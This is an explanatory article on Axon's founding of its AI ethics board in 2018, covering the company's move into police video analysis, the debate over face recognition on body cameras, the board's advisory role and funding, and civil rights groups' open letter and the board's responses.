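# The founding of Axon's AI ethics board in 2018 and its early critics

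## How a Taser company came to work on artificial intelligence

Axon Enterprise is an American company, based in Scottsdale, Arizona, that sells weapons, cameras and software to police forces. Rick and Tom Smith founded it in 1993. Until April 2017 it was called TASER International, after its best-known product, the Taser, a handheld weapon that immobilises a person with an electric current. By 2018 it also led the American market for body-worn cameras, which officers wear on their uniforms to record encounters with the public. On 26 April 2018 Axon announced an outside board to advise it on the ethics of its artificial intelligence (AI). The same day, 42 civil rights, technology and community groups sent the board an open letter asking it to declare some products unethical. By then Axon held a vast archive of police video and had spent a little over a year building software to analyse it.

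In 2016, weapons still brought in $202.6 million of the company's $268.2 million in revenue, mostly through replacement cartridges, according to Reuters' *Taser Changes Name in Shift to Software, Services for Police* (2017). The rest came from cameras and from Evidence.com, a cloud service where police agencies store and manage video and other digital evidence, typically on five-year subscriptions. Evidence.com's revenue was only $11.7 million that year, but it had nearly doubled. Cameras increase demand for the service, since each one records hours of footage that a department must store securely and be able to produce in court. Axon (2018) told its shareholders that in the last quarter of 2017, cameras and software made up $30.2 million of its $94.7 million in sales, almost a third.

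Cities bought the cameras largely as a check on their own officers. In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, and months of protest followed. The *Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy* (2015), written for a Senate hearing on body cameras, named Ferguson, Staten Island, North Charleston and Baltimore as places grieving over deaths in police encounters. The research institute Data & Society (2015) described a country "captivated with the promise" of cameras that would hold police accountable. *Real-Time Face Recognition Threatens to Turn Cops’ Body Cameras Into Surveillance Machines* (2017), from the news site The Intercept, reports that President Obama's administration spent more than $20 million on supplying the cameras.

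The evidence that cameras changed police behaviour was mixed. Axon pointed its shareholders to a study in Las Vegas, where complaints about the use of force fell 37% after officers began wearing its cameras. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, cited the largest study up to then, from 2017, which found no effect on the use of force or complaints.

### The turn to AI in 2017

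All this video created work for police departments. Before a department released a recording, someone had to find and blur the faces of bystanders, sometimes almost frame by frame. Officers still typed reports about events their cameras had already captured, and nobody watched most of the footage.

On 9 February 2017 the company announced two purchases meant to change that. It bought Dextro, a start-up whose software made the contents of video searchable. It also bought a computer-vision team at Misfit from Misfit's owner, Fossil Group. The purchases added "nearly 20 researchers and engineers", according to TASER International's *TASER Makes Two Acquisitions to Create “Axon AI”* (2017). GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the new group would be centred in that city.

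Rick Smith, the chief executive, described the plan in an interview for Police1's *What TASER’s acquisition of 2 AI companies means*. He said redaction, the blurring of faces and other private details, would probably be among the "first, easiest wins". Reports would come next. A camera would record an incident and upload the video, software would label and transcribe it, and the result would go into the department's records system, so that police records would be "recorded, not typed". Smith told a reporter for Quartz's *America’s largest body-camera supplier is giving police free AI* about another use, which would have served cities' original purpose in buying the cameras. The company was training software on footage that reviewers had already examined for misconduct, so that it could search old video for raised voices, racial slurs or the jolting picture from a running officer's camera.

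The archive mattered because machine-learning software learns from examples. Engineers give a program many labelled examples, and it adjusts itself until its answers fit the labels, so they don't have to write rules for recognising a gun or a licence plate. Dextro's founder, David Luan, said in the TASER International announcement that the method needs large volumes of video, and that the company's customers managed the biggest collection of police footage and annotations in existence. The annotations matter as much as the pictures, because an officer who blurs a face by hand also marks its position in the frame, which the software can learn from. Smith told Police1 that more than a hundred thousand officers were working on these videos and called the result a "feedback loop".

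Axon opened a centre for training AI on police data in May 2018. Agencies had to opt in before Axon could use their material, including footage it stored for them, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Announces CJIS-Compliant Artificial Intelligence Training Center* (2018). The centre's first project was reading licence plates. Other work in progress included recognising vehicles, transcribing speech and detecting events such as foot chases.

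The company changed its name to Axon on 5 April 2017 and at the same time offered American police a free camera for each officer and a free year of Evidence.com. Reuters called the offer a gamble that departments would later pay for subscriptions. Smith reasoned that an agency that had used the service for five years would seldom leave. The offer was also likely to put more cameras into use, which would produce more of the video the AI group hoped to learn from.

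The company's ambitions for that material were in dispute within weeks. The Intercept's *Taser Will Use Police Body Camera Videos “to Anticipate Criminal Activity”* drew attention to a 34-page report on police technology that the company had published earlier in 2017. In it, the company described using its store of data "to anticipate criminal activity" and to "predict future events". It invited officers to imagine learning at once whether someone had a criminal record, or receiving an alert when a person's demeanour changed and that person "may now be a threat". A spokesperson answered that "Axon is not building predictive policing" and that machine learning would for now be used only to improve "workflow". The two accounts can both be true, because the spokesperson was describing what engineers were building that spring, while the report described what the company wanted police chiefs to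 look forward to. But Smith was promoting the longer-term vision too. In a magazine profile that The Intercept cites, he argued that real-time AI could have helped the officer who killed Philando Castile, a Black motorist, by telling him that Castile had a gun licence and no record of violence. Software would have to identify the person before it could send such an alert.

### One supplier for most big cities

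The archive grew quickly. The company hosted more than 5.2 petabytes of customer data in February 2017 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). It moved 20 petabytes to Microsoft's cloud that December, and by May 2018 Evidence.com held more than 24. Axon reported that 37 of the 69 major-city police agencies in the United States, including those in Los Angeles, Chicago, Philadelphia and Washington, had bought its cameras or evidence software by the end of 2017. Axon (2018) reported more than 18,000 law enforcement customers in over 100 countries when it announced the board. Many of those must have bought only Tasers, since a year later the company was selling body cameras in just six countries.

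In early May 2018, about a week after the board first met, Axon acquired Vievu, then the second-largest maker of body cameras, according to Police Magazine. Axon (2018) listed Vievu's customers as hundreds of agencies, including the police of New York, Miami-Dade, Phoenix, Oakland and Aurora, Colorado. If those five are on the same list of 69 major-city agencies, Axon's share of that list rose from a little over half to about three in five.

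The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, challenged Axon's purchase of Vievu in January 2020. Its complaint (FTC, 2020) called Axon the dominant supplier of camera systems to large city police departments. It also alleged that customers rarely switch, because moving stored video and retraining officers is hard and expensive, and that Axon and Vievu had been competing on features such as computer-assisted blurring of faces. Axon replied that Vievu's owner, Safariland, had come to it as "buyer of last resort". A federal appeals court halted the proceedings before trial, leaving the allegations unproven, and the case is now closed, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Axon Enterprise, Inc., a corporation, and Safariland, LLC*.

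Even by Axon's own figures, a decision about what its cameras should do would affect most of the country's big police departments, and it could take effect quickly. Harlan Yu of Upturn, a technology policy group, told The Intercept in 2017 that for many camera systems live face recognition was "just a software update away".

### What software can do with a face

People use "face recognition" loosely for several different things, and much of the later argument depends on the differences. The first report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board (2019) sets out the distinctions Axon draws between detection, re-identification and matching. The table adds live use and the two kinds of error.

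| Term | Meaning | Police example |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Software finds that a face is present in an image, without identifying the person | A records clerk blurs every bystander before releasing a video |
| Re-identification | Software finds the same face again in a video where it has already picked that face out | The blur stays on a witness who walks out of the picture and comes back |
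| Face recognition, or face matching | Software identifies a person by matching a face to a database of known faces | A detective compares a still of a robber with booking photographs |
| Real-time face recognition | Software does the same on live video | A camera alerts an officer that a passer-by is on a watch list, the set of people whose faces the system looks for |
| False positive | The system declares a match for the wrong person | An officer stops an innocent driver whom the system took for a fugitive |
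| False negative | The system fails to match a person who is in the database | An officer walks past a missing child and gets no alert |

A matching system typically scores each comparison, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a match. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list but also flags more people who aren't on it. The Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board thought the right threshold depends on the task. In a search for a missing person with dementia, extra false positives may be worth accepting. With a most-wanted list they are more dangerous, because an alert primes an officer for a confrontation with someone who may have done nothing.

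Live use also produces more errors because the system checks more faces. Suppose it wrongly flags one face in a thousand. A detective with a single photograph would seldom get a false match, but a patrol officer whose camera scans 3,000 faces a day would get about three false alerts, whether or not anyone on the list had walked by.

Smith told Quartz that Axon's work in 2017 involved finding faces in order to blur them, and that the company was "not doing facial identification of individuals". He would not promise that it never would. If Axon held back, he said, others might not, and the technology could be very helpful where its use was open to inspection. The technical line is also less firm than the table suggests. The Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board noted that engineers retain what they learn while building detection and re-identification, and that this knowledge could be used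 for other purposes.

### Warnings before April 2018

Almost as soon as police forces rushed to buy body cameras, people worried that the cameras might turn from a check on the police into a tool for watching everyone else. A body-worn camera points away from the officer, so it mostly records the public. Common Dreams' *Accountability Not Surveillance* (2015) reported that civil liberties advocates raised this concern with a presidential task force on policing early that year. In May, EPIC (2015) told the Senate that it opposed the cameras altogether, because they could become one more surveillance technology aimed at the most marginalised people and there were better ways to hold police to account. It warned that year that body cameras "could easily become a system of mass surveillance".

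Other groups accepted cameras on certain conditions. In the same month, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights announced the NAACP LDF's *Civil Rights Principles on Body Worn Cameras*. The principles asked departments to write their camera policies in public and to set narrow purposes for the footage. They also said that face recognition in particular "must be carefully limited", because cameras could intensify surveillance in communities of color that were already heavily policed.

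Few departments took the advice. Yu and colleagues at Upturn looked at 50 big-city departments in August 2016 and found only six whose policies dealt with face recognition or other biometrics, The Intercept reported. Even those policies were incomplete. Baltimore barred face recognition on stored video but not live video, and Boston restricted what the cameras themselves could do but not later analysis of their footage. Meanwhile, a Johns Hopkins University survey funded by the Justice Department found that at least nine of 38 camera makers already had face recognition or had left room to add it.

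In March 2017 a committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on police use of face recognition. Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school, said that adding live face recognition to body cameras would "redefine the nature of public spaces". He said people might stay away from a protest or a gun rights rally if the government could secretly identify everyone there. His centre's researchers had estimated that searchable government databases already held the faces of half of American adults. A witness from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the FBI did not test its own system for false positives and so could not know how often it matched the wrong person.

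Early in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial software for classifying faces by gender, an easier task than recognising a person, had its highest error rates for dark-skinned women. Upturn's *Letter to Axon's AI Ethics Board on Face Recognition and Body-Worn Cameras* cites their study.

Another criticism concerned the archive and applied even to software that never identified a face. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told The Intercept in 2017 that police create the data from which such systems learn. Officers decide whom to stop and arrest, and an algorithm then makes those choices look like objective facts. Cathy O'Neil, a writer on algorithms, described how the effect can reinforce itself. If police have long patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily for minor offences, they will have recorded more offences there. Software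 that learns from those records sends more patrols to the same streets, which produce more such records. Body-camera footage adds another problem because it shows events from the officer's side and officers are likely to label it. A program could therefore learn to class as aggressive whatever behaviour officers tend to call aggressive.

The company answered that video is closer to what happened than a written report, so it could help expose bias. That is a fair point about a single encounter, where a recording can contradict an officer's account. But it doesn't answer O'Neil's objection, because even an accurate recording of every stop reflects a skewed choice of whom to stop.

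By the spring of 2017 the company was promising an ethics board as part of its answer to such concerns. Carol Rose, who led the American Civil Liberties Union in Massachusetts, told Quartz that such a board would still be serving a company with "profit motives and a bottom line", and that protecting people was the state's job.

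## What the board was set up to do, and the case for it

About a year later, on 26 April 2018, the promised board of eight outside advisers met for the first time at Axon's headquarters in Scottsdale, and the company announced their names the same day. Axon (2018) said their mission was to give the company "expert guidance", with particular attention to the effect of AI on communities. They would meet twice a year, and Axon would publish one or two reports a year on their work. The first report was to contain guidelines for AI development that the members would set at the April meeting. It came out in June 2019.

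A board of named outsiders was unusual. Google and Microsoft already had internal AI ethics boards but had released little about the boards' members or work, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*.

Three of the board's eight members came from policing. Vera Bumpers ran the Houston Metro Police Department, Walter McNeil was sheriff of Leon County, Florida, and Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, was president of the Police Foundation, a research organisation. Ali Farhadi was a computer scientist at the University of Washington who also ran the company Xnor.ai. Miles Brundage studied AI policy at the University of Oxford. Barry Friedman was a law professor at New York University, and Tracy Ann Kosa and Jeremy Gillula were privacy specialists. Gillula worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that signed the coalition's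 letter to the board. MuckRock noted that he served in a personal capacity. Axon's announcement did not name his employer.

Axon picked all eight board members, after some consultation with a few of them. It also invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most declined. Axon announced three more members the following March (Axon, 2019).

### Advice without a veto

The board's job was to guide and advise, "not to formally approve particular products", as the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board put it, and it could not stop a product. The members seem to have understood this. On the day of the first meeting, Friedman said he would have been surprised if Axon had given them any power to block its decisions, according to Route Fifty's *Artificial Intelligence for Policing Stirs Ethics Concerns*. Early in 2019, Gillula told MuckRock that the board's power was "the ability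 to speak" and that, as far as he knew, it couldn't force anyone at Axon to do anything.

In principle, board members could comment on anything Axon sold, including Tasers. They had neither the time nor the expertise for that, so they focused on AI products that Axon was developing or considering. They could also propose their own ideas, which Axon was free to ignore.

A board that can only speak needs to know what the company is planning. At the first meeting the members therefore agreed on six operating principles, written as promises from Axon to the board. In plain words, Axon promised to:

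1. let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and do so before launching a product that raised ethical concerns;
2. build tools for overseeing how police use its technology in the field, and keep the board informed about them;
3. explain what its algorithms are for and how they work, how someone might misuse them, and what Axon was doing to prevent that;
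4. describe the data on which it trained each model, the biases that data might contain, and what it had done about them;
5. list every input an algorithm uses when it runs;
6. describe how it keeps data secure and private.

The list of inputs could matter a good deal because it would show, for example, whether a program for flagging dangerous encounters took account of the neighbourhood.

Almost all of this concerns information. Nothing in the principles obliged Axon to follow the board's advice or to give reasons for rejecting it. The promise of consultation also depended on which risks were judged substantial, and the principles don't specify who decides. When Axon announced a plan for drones armed with Tasers in 2022, Friedman believed the company had broken that promise. He told The Markup, in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), that he had begged Smith not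 to go public without consulting the board "as our operating principles required". The members who objected had no way to enforce the principle, and they resigned. Even then, Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues acknowledged in *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* that they had all joined understanding that they were "advisory only".

Axon and the board also appointed two ombudspeople to hear ethical concerns from employees. One was Mike Wagers, an Axon vice president who was outside the AI team's chain of command but was also the company's main liaison with the board. Employees who preferred not to confide in a vice president could go to Kosa, the board's own ombudsperson, who had met with staff by June 2019. This gave the board a possible source of information outside management. Otherwise, it relied heavily on Axon's briefings and answers to the board's written questions.

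### Secrecy and pay

Every member signed a limited non-disclosure agreement that protected trade secrets and kept everything about a product confidential while Axon was developing it. Members could discuss a product freely once Axon made it public, but had to keep quiet about any product Axon abandoned.

Under the rule on abandoned products, outsiders might never learn of a bad idea that the board had talked Axon out of. In its 2019 report, the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board wrote that its deliberations appeared to have changed which products Axon developed, but outsiders had little means of checking this. In practice, Axon was more relaxed than the agreements required. It encouraged members to talk about their general thinking. As far as members knew, it also agreed whenever they asked to give the press something that the agreements might cover. At least one reversal became public.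 In 2020, Axon dropped a feature that would have let people send web pages and social media posts to the police as evidence, after the board raised concerns, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*.

Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting, so a member who attended both meetings could receive $15,000, plus travel expenses. Some members took the money, some refused it and some gave it to charity. The board considered the payments appropriate because the work took a lot of time.

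### The Policing Project as staff

Friedman founded the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, in 2015 to make policing more democratically accountable. It was first connected with the board through Friedman's seat, and later took on a larger role because of complaints about the meetings.

Axon took its operating principles so seriously that its presentations filled much of the first two meetings. Members had little time left to talk to one another, and they hadn't been able to study the material beforehand. They learned that one product was in development only shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. The board attributed these problems to a new organisation still learning how to work, not to ill intent. Axon began sending briefings in advance, often as short videos. It also asked the Policing Project to staff the board and notified the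 other members, none of whom objected.

From then on the Project's staff, chiefly Farhang Heydari, drafted the agendas, led discussions, looked over Axon's materials before meetings and worked on the board's reports. Axon paid the Project $20,000 toward the cost of staffing the board and preparing the first report.

Axon thought this would give the board more independence and direction. That view has some merit, because whoever writes the agenda decides whether the board spends its time watching a product demonstration or debating whether the product should exist. The Project now largely made that decision, and the board reported that Axon had cooperated throughout. The Project also had its own reasons for taking part. The United States has about 18,000 police departments but only a few large companies that specialise in selling them technology, so a change at one supplier can reach many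 departments. In NYU Law's *Can law enforcement be both tech-driven and just?*, Friedman described enlisting vendors in the design as one of the best ways to protect civil liberties and racial justice.

But the arrangement also meant that Axon was paying the organisers of its own review. Some years later, a coalition of New York University law students attacked the Project for taking money from police suppliers, including Axon. According to The Nation's *The NYU Policing Project's Dirty Money Dilemma*, the students accused the Project of working to "sanitize and legitimize" a version of public safety that relies on weapons and surveillance, and called on it to refuse such money. Shakeer Rahman, a lawyer with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which supported the students, asked people to imagine coal companies paying professors to write the rules on climate change and mine safety. Friedman answered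 that the Project discloses its funding, and he asked readers to judge its research on its merits. He also said its audit of a surveillance plane over Baltimore had helped lead federal courts to find that surveillance unconstitutional.

Twenty thousand dollars is a small sum, and the report it helped to pay for advised Axon against putting face recognition on body cameras, so it is hard to argue that Axon bought a favourable finding. The students, however, thought a university centre lends a police supplier respectability by working with it at all, and a critical report might even add to that effect. Under the new arrangement, the Project largely took over the agenda, but Axon had chosen the Project and the board still depended on Axon's money.

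### Smith's case: not yet, but probably

On the day of the announcement, the Washington Post story *Facial recognition may be coming to a police body camera near you* (Harwell, 2018) reported Smith's position on face recognition, the product that most worried the critics. Smith said that Axon was not building it but that the technology was "under active consideration". He acknowledged that it could be biased and that people could misuse it, but he didn't think the police should have to rely on chance or an officer's memory to catch dangerous people. He said that keeping such tools from them would be "naive and counterproductive", and that officers in the 2020s could not go on working with 1990s technology.

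He went further in NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018). He argued that an officer may have to make a life-or-death decision based only on personal perceptions and prejudices, and that a computer could improve that decision by supplying better information. He blamed the higher error rates for minorities on the data developers had used for training, and said Axon would study the problem closely before deploying anything. He answered the objection that police would misuse the technology by saying that some forces around the world abuse batons and guns, yet police still need them. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the risk of misuse is enough to condemn a tool, but it doesn't show that police need facial recognition.

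Smith opposed declaring a whole technology unethical and never developing it, but he was not asking to allow every use. Axon's spokesman, Steve Tuttle, hoped the board would produce principles that put certain uses off-limits, according to Engadget's *Axon opens ethics board to guide its use of AI* (2018).

In August an analyst asked on an earnings call whether Axon would charge extra for face recognition. Smith answered that it would likely be a premium service, according to the transcript from Axon (2018). He added that Axon had no team developing it and no launch date, because the technology was not accurate enough for operational decisions. The Register put that warning in its headline, *America's top maker of cop body cameras says facial-recog AI isn't safe* (2018). But Smith also said Axon would bring the technology to market once the company could see it becoming accurate enough and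 understood what privacy and accountability controls the public would accept.

There is some evidence that Axon had already done more than think about face recognition. In June 2018 Gizmodo reported that the head of Kairos, a face recognition company, said Kairos had turned down a request from Axon for such a system. Axon responded that it was not developing the technology but saw value in it, and that it constantly evaluated technologies of all kinds. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can ask about buying a system without building one.

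Smith was open about why the company wanted advice before it had a product. Police1's sponsored article *With great power comes great responsibility* describes him explaining the reason on stage at an Axon event. He recalled that people feared designer babies and escaped viruses when the American government began sequencing human DNA, and that the project set up a programme to study its ethical, legal and social implications. Smith thought genetic medicine would never have come about if the public had turned against the work. He said AI "could die an early death" if people panicked and states passed laws against it, and this was one reason for the board. So part of its purpose, for Smith, was to keep AI acceptable enough to sell. A company that fears a backlash has a real motive to listen, so this purpose doesn't make the board a sham, but the motive is strongest where the public is likely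 to notice a mistake.

### Why the members joined

Friedman told Route Fifty that he felt an "extraordinary amount of nervousness" about real-time face recognition on body cameras, which Smith was considering, and that he did not intend to endorse anything Axon did. He still thought something like the board was "desperately needed", because technology often shapes policing more than the public's considered choices do.

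The Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board later gave a fuller account of its members' reasons. They thought legislatures and courts were slow to react to new technology, so companies had to govern themselves to some degree in the meantime. Even a leading company was unlikely to have the expertise to do that alone. This partly answers Carol Rose's objection that protecting the public is the state's job. The members agreed that the country could not leave regulation entirely to private companies, and they called on federal, state and local governments to regulate face recognition. They saw the board as a useful step before those laws came.

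The board's members chose Axon because its size gave them a chance to influence police technology well beyond one company. Most also joined because Axon had promised them a high degree of independence and access to information. By June 2019 they reported that Axon had always supplied the information they asked for. Bueermann, who had helped start the board, was encouraged that Smith sat through the whole first meeting.

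Their most practical argument was that changing a design costs little while it is still a plan, and that a company that has spent little on an idea can drop it more easily. Engineers who know from the start that a product must keep a record of each use can design it to do so. If the request comes when the product is nearly finished, it may require expensive rework, and the company has more reason to refuse. The board therefore wanted to hear about products before Axon began designing them. The operating principles were looser. They included a promise to discuss a risky technology when Axon was "considering" it, but the only firm deadline they set was the launch.

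The board would not restrain Axon's competitors. Friedman told Route Fifty that other vendors were "rushing ahead" with face recognition on body cameras, and that it would be great if the whole industry had a board like Axon's. That summer, Brundage wrote to Gizmodo, for its article *Who Will Police Police Drones?*, that one responsible company would not be enough when other suppliers had different standards and some local policies were too permissive. In 2017, Smith had argued against ruling out face recognition because others might sell it if Axon didn't. Friedman thought the competition was a reason to bind other vendors too. He told Gizmodo that if vendors and police departments did not start to regulate themselves, they would soon "find themselves regulated".

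## The open letter from 42 groups and the answers it received

On the day of its first meeting, the board received an open letter written by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Upturn, and the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown's law school. Another 39 civil rights, racial justice and community organisations also signed it, according to The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Groups Urge Strong Ethical Review of Axon’s Police Technology*.

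Early counts of the signatories varied. Harwell gave the number as 30 in one version of the Washington Post story. Segarra (2018), in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*, wrote "more than 40", and Biometric Update's *Police body camera maker Axon weighs implementation of real-time facial recognition* gave "more than three dozen". Upturn, one of the letter's three authors, wrote that 41 others had joined them, which would make 44. The published list has 42 names, with the Leadership Conference and its Education Fund counted separately.

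The signatories include large national bodies, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP and UnidosUS, and small local ones. Five of the groups have North Carolina in their names. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) signed although its employee Jeremy Gillula had just joined the board. He took no part in writing or reviewing the letter.

The signatories expressed "strong interest" in the board's work and looked forward to engaging with it. They wrote in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Axon AI Ethics Board regarding Ethical Product Development* that American police had a documented history of racial discrimination, and that companies that sell to the police sometimes make the problem worse. Like earlier critics, the coalition thought body cameras were becoming surveillance tools, concentrated in heavily policed communities. It wanted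 the board to hold Axon to its stated commitment to "getting it right".

The coalition demanded that the board declare some products unethical, put the people most affected by policing at the centre of its work, limit what police do with Axon's products after buying them, and review everything digital that Axon sold.

### Live face recognition

The coalition wrote that certain products are "categorically unethical to deploy". Its chief example was real-time face recognition on live video from body-worn cameras, and it said that Axon "must not offer or enable this feature". The word "enable" seems to also rule out letting another company's software run face recognition on Axon's cameras.

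One of the coalition's several reasons, which Bedoya had also put to Congress, was that people may stay away from a protest if they expect the police to identify them. This effect on free speech and association doesn't depend on the software making mistakes, and if anything, people have more to fear from software that works well.

The coalition also objected because of the risk of error. It wrote that research indicated face recognition would never be perfectly accurate, and that its accuracy would probably differ by race and gender. Officers would sometimes mistake innocent people for suspects, and the burden would fall more heavily on some groups. A detective at a desk has time to check a match, but Harlan Yu of Upturn told Route Fifty that an officer on patrol has a gun and must make "a split second decision". The coalition warned that such errors could be fatal.

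It also warned that an alert could prime an officer to see someone as more dangerous than they are and to use more force than the situation requires. This could happen even when the match is correct, for example if the system identifies a man with an old conviction who is walking home.

The coalition concluded that "no policy or safeguard" could reduce these risks enough for Axon ever to sell the feature. Its case for a permanent ban depends on this claim, which is also the one it supported least. It didn't examine particular safeguards, such as a very short watch list or a supervisor's approval for each scan. The claim is more convincing for the risk to protest than for the risk of misidentification, because better software can reduce wrong matches but can't reassure people who are afraid of being recognised. A rule against scanning protesters would help only if protesters believed that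 officers followed it.

Yu said the groups wanted to "draw a bright ethical line", according to Stanford CIS's *Axon's police body cams could be getting an AI upgrade*. In June 2019 the board advised Axon against face matching only for the time being, mainly because the technology was too unreliable, and left open whether its use on body cameras could ever be justified.

#### The evidence on unequal errors

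The coalition cited one study, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, one of the letter's signatories. The two researchers assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, a set more evenly balanced by gender and skin tone than earlier test sets. They used the photographs to test commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classifies faces as male or female.

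On average, the three systems were right 99% of the time for lighter-skinned men and 70% of the time for darker-skinned women, according to a later version of the Washington Post story, reposted by the video-analysis company BriefCam. Random guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. A single accuracy figure for all the photographs would have hidden most of the gap between the two groups.

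The coalition acknowledged in a footnote that this was a "far simpler" task than face recognition. It was reasonable to suspect that software that did poorly on the easier task would also do poorly on the harder one. But the study did not measure false matches, the errors that could lead an officer to stop the wrong person. It also tested particular products at a particular time, and their makers could improve them. The coalition had more direct support a year later, when the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board wrote that face recognition itself performed worse on people of color, women and young people, with more false positives and false negatives.

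#### A narrower ban than some reports described

The only product the coalition named as categorically unethical was live face recognition on body-worn cameras. The ban it sought would not have covered a detective who compares a still from stored video with booking photographs. But The Washington Post reported that the letter "urged an outright ban on face recognition", and IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*, a summary for privacy professionals, also said the groups had asked Axon to ban any face recognition initiative.

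The coalition didn't necessarily approve of such searches. It called live recognition the "chief" example, which implied that there were others, and its demand on downstream use could have led the board to oppose more products. In response to the letter, Rick Smith told NPR that Axon agreed "philosophically with the issues that were raised" but objected to ruling out a whole technology. His objection answered the ban described in newspapers better than the one in the letter, because someone can accept face recognition in a records office and still reject it on patrol.

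### The voices of heavily policed communities

The coalition described the board's members as well respected but told them their work would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred people in the most heavily policed communities. It asked in particular for survivors of mass incarceration, survivors of police violence, and people who live closely among them. Yu told Route Fifty that no one on the board directly represented the people Axon's technology affected most.

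The board responded to the complaint in its first report, in June 2019, and reprinted the whole letter there. It explained that most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited had declined, some of them partly because of the non-disclosure agreement. The board regretted their absence but thought the agreement had encouraged frank discussion without preventing members from speaking publicly. It did not name those who declined or give their number, so it is unclear how many worked for groups that signed the letter.

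The critics bear part of the responsibility for the board's makeup, since advocates who declined seats can't fairly blame Axon alone for who filled them. But the board's explanation doesn't fully answer the coalition, which had asked for people with direct experience of prison and police violence. The board described invitations to members of an advocacy community, who may not have had that experience.

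In March 2019 Axon announced three new board members. Mecole Jordan ran the United Congress of Community and Religious Organizations, Christy Lopez taught at Georgetown's law school, and Kathleen O'Toole had led the police in Seattle and Boston. The existing members had suggested and ratified the additions, so Axon no longer chose members alone. All three newcomers served at some point on the subcommittee on face recognition, the subject that most worried the coalition. The share of seats held by people from policing hardly changed, going from three of eight to four of eleven.

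The board wrote that it now had "at least one member from affected communities". It said it did not claim to represent everyone with a stake in Axon's products and was "not as diverse as it should be", though it thought it did better than similar boards. Some members also worried about the board choosing its own successors, and in April 2019 they discussed a more orderly way to nominate people.

The board later gained Chris Harris of Texas Appleseed in 2020 and Rebekah Delsol of the Open Society Justice Initiative in 2021, but also three more former police leaders, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. Since its early meetings, the board had told Axon that the company's real customer was the community a police agency serves. In response, Axon hired Regina Holloway, a former defence lawyer who had worked at the Policing Project, as vice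 president of community impact, and set up a Community Coalition under her to advise its product teams.

The new group gave communities a way to reach Axon's engineers, which they had lacked in 2018. But a company executive ran it, and the coalition had asked for those communities to be at the centre of the board's own deliberations. The board admitted its fault on representation and partly corrected it, but did not meet the coalition's demand.

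### What police do with the products

The third demand concerned downstream use. Good design can prevent some abuses, the coalition wrote, but Axon also had to act on what customers did after a sale. It suggested several ways:

- Axon could write contracts that forbid unethical uses and let it withdraw a product from a customer that breaks the terms.
- It could refuse to sell a feature until the agency adopts safeguards that are public, enforceable and supported by the communities affected.
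- It could design products so that the public can more easily find out how police use them.

If none of this worked for a particular product, the coalition wanted the board to recommend against developing or selling it.

In the board's meetings, Axon at first said it could do little because it could not dictate customers' policies or how they used its products, and could not feasibly police misuse. The board "continually pushed back", pointing out that Axon already controlled some aspects of how customers used its products. It urged Axon to build products that, as far as possible, could not be used in troubling ways and that left records that were easy to audit. The members believed that Axon's leaders had listened, but they reported no firm commitment and wrote that "time will tell where it leads".

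At least one member, Gillula, accepted part of Axon's position. He told MuckRock in early 2019 that communities should set local policies for surveillance technology and agreed that it was "not Axon's place" to decide them. He wanted Axon instead to press its customers, perhaps in training material, on whether they had a policy and had published it.

Gillula's concern is serious, since few people would want a weapons company to write the rules for their police. But the coalition's proposal on sales largely avoids the problem, because Axon would not have to write the policy, only withhold the feature until the agency had one that met basic conditions, including support from the people affected. That would give residents some leverage they otherwise lack. It would also cost Axon sales, which may be why the company found the idea hard to accept.

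In its first report, the board partly met the coalition's demand. It rejected Axon's claim to be powerless and agreed with the coalition about product design. It otherwise relied on government regulation and did not take up the proposals to set contract terms or refuse sales, which would have put Axon in conflict with its customers.

### Reviewing every digital product

The coalition wanted a wider review because Axon might use data from any of its digital products to develop future AI, and because products without AI raised their own ethical problems. It warned, for example, that careless handling of the large amount of evidence on Evidence.com could endanger officers and civilians. It also warned that Axon Citizen, which lets the public send tips and evidence to the police, could amplify racial bias in whom people report.

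The board replied that it had too little time and expertise to vet everything. For example, it received a short briefing on a new Taser, a new body camera and a dashboard camera but did not deliberate on them.

For products it could not examine, the board offered a method that Axon's staff could use themselves. They would describe a proposed use, ask what benefits it would bring, and then ask what harm it would do to society, all before considering a design. If they found no meaningful benefit, they were to stop there. The questions about harm covered misuse, privacy, racial disparities and whether more people would be stopped or arrested. By the end of 2020, according to the Policing Project, Axon had built this method into its product development. The method allows ethical review of more products than eleven part-time advisers could manage, but the reviewers work for the company that hopes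 to sell those products.

#### Licence plate readers

The board's most substantial work beyond face recognition began when Axon disclosed a plan to add licence plate readers to its dashboard cameras. A plate reader photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text and usually stores it with the time and place. Most systems also compare the plate with a list of wanted vehicles and alert the officer to a match. Early versions for patrol cars cost nearly $25,000 per vehicle, so most agencies could afford only a few. Axon's version would scan three lanes of traffic at once and could make it practical to equip a whole fleet.

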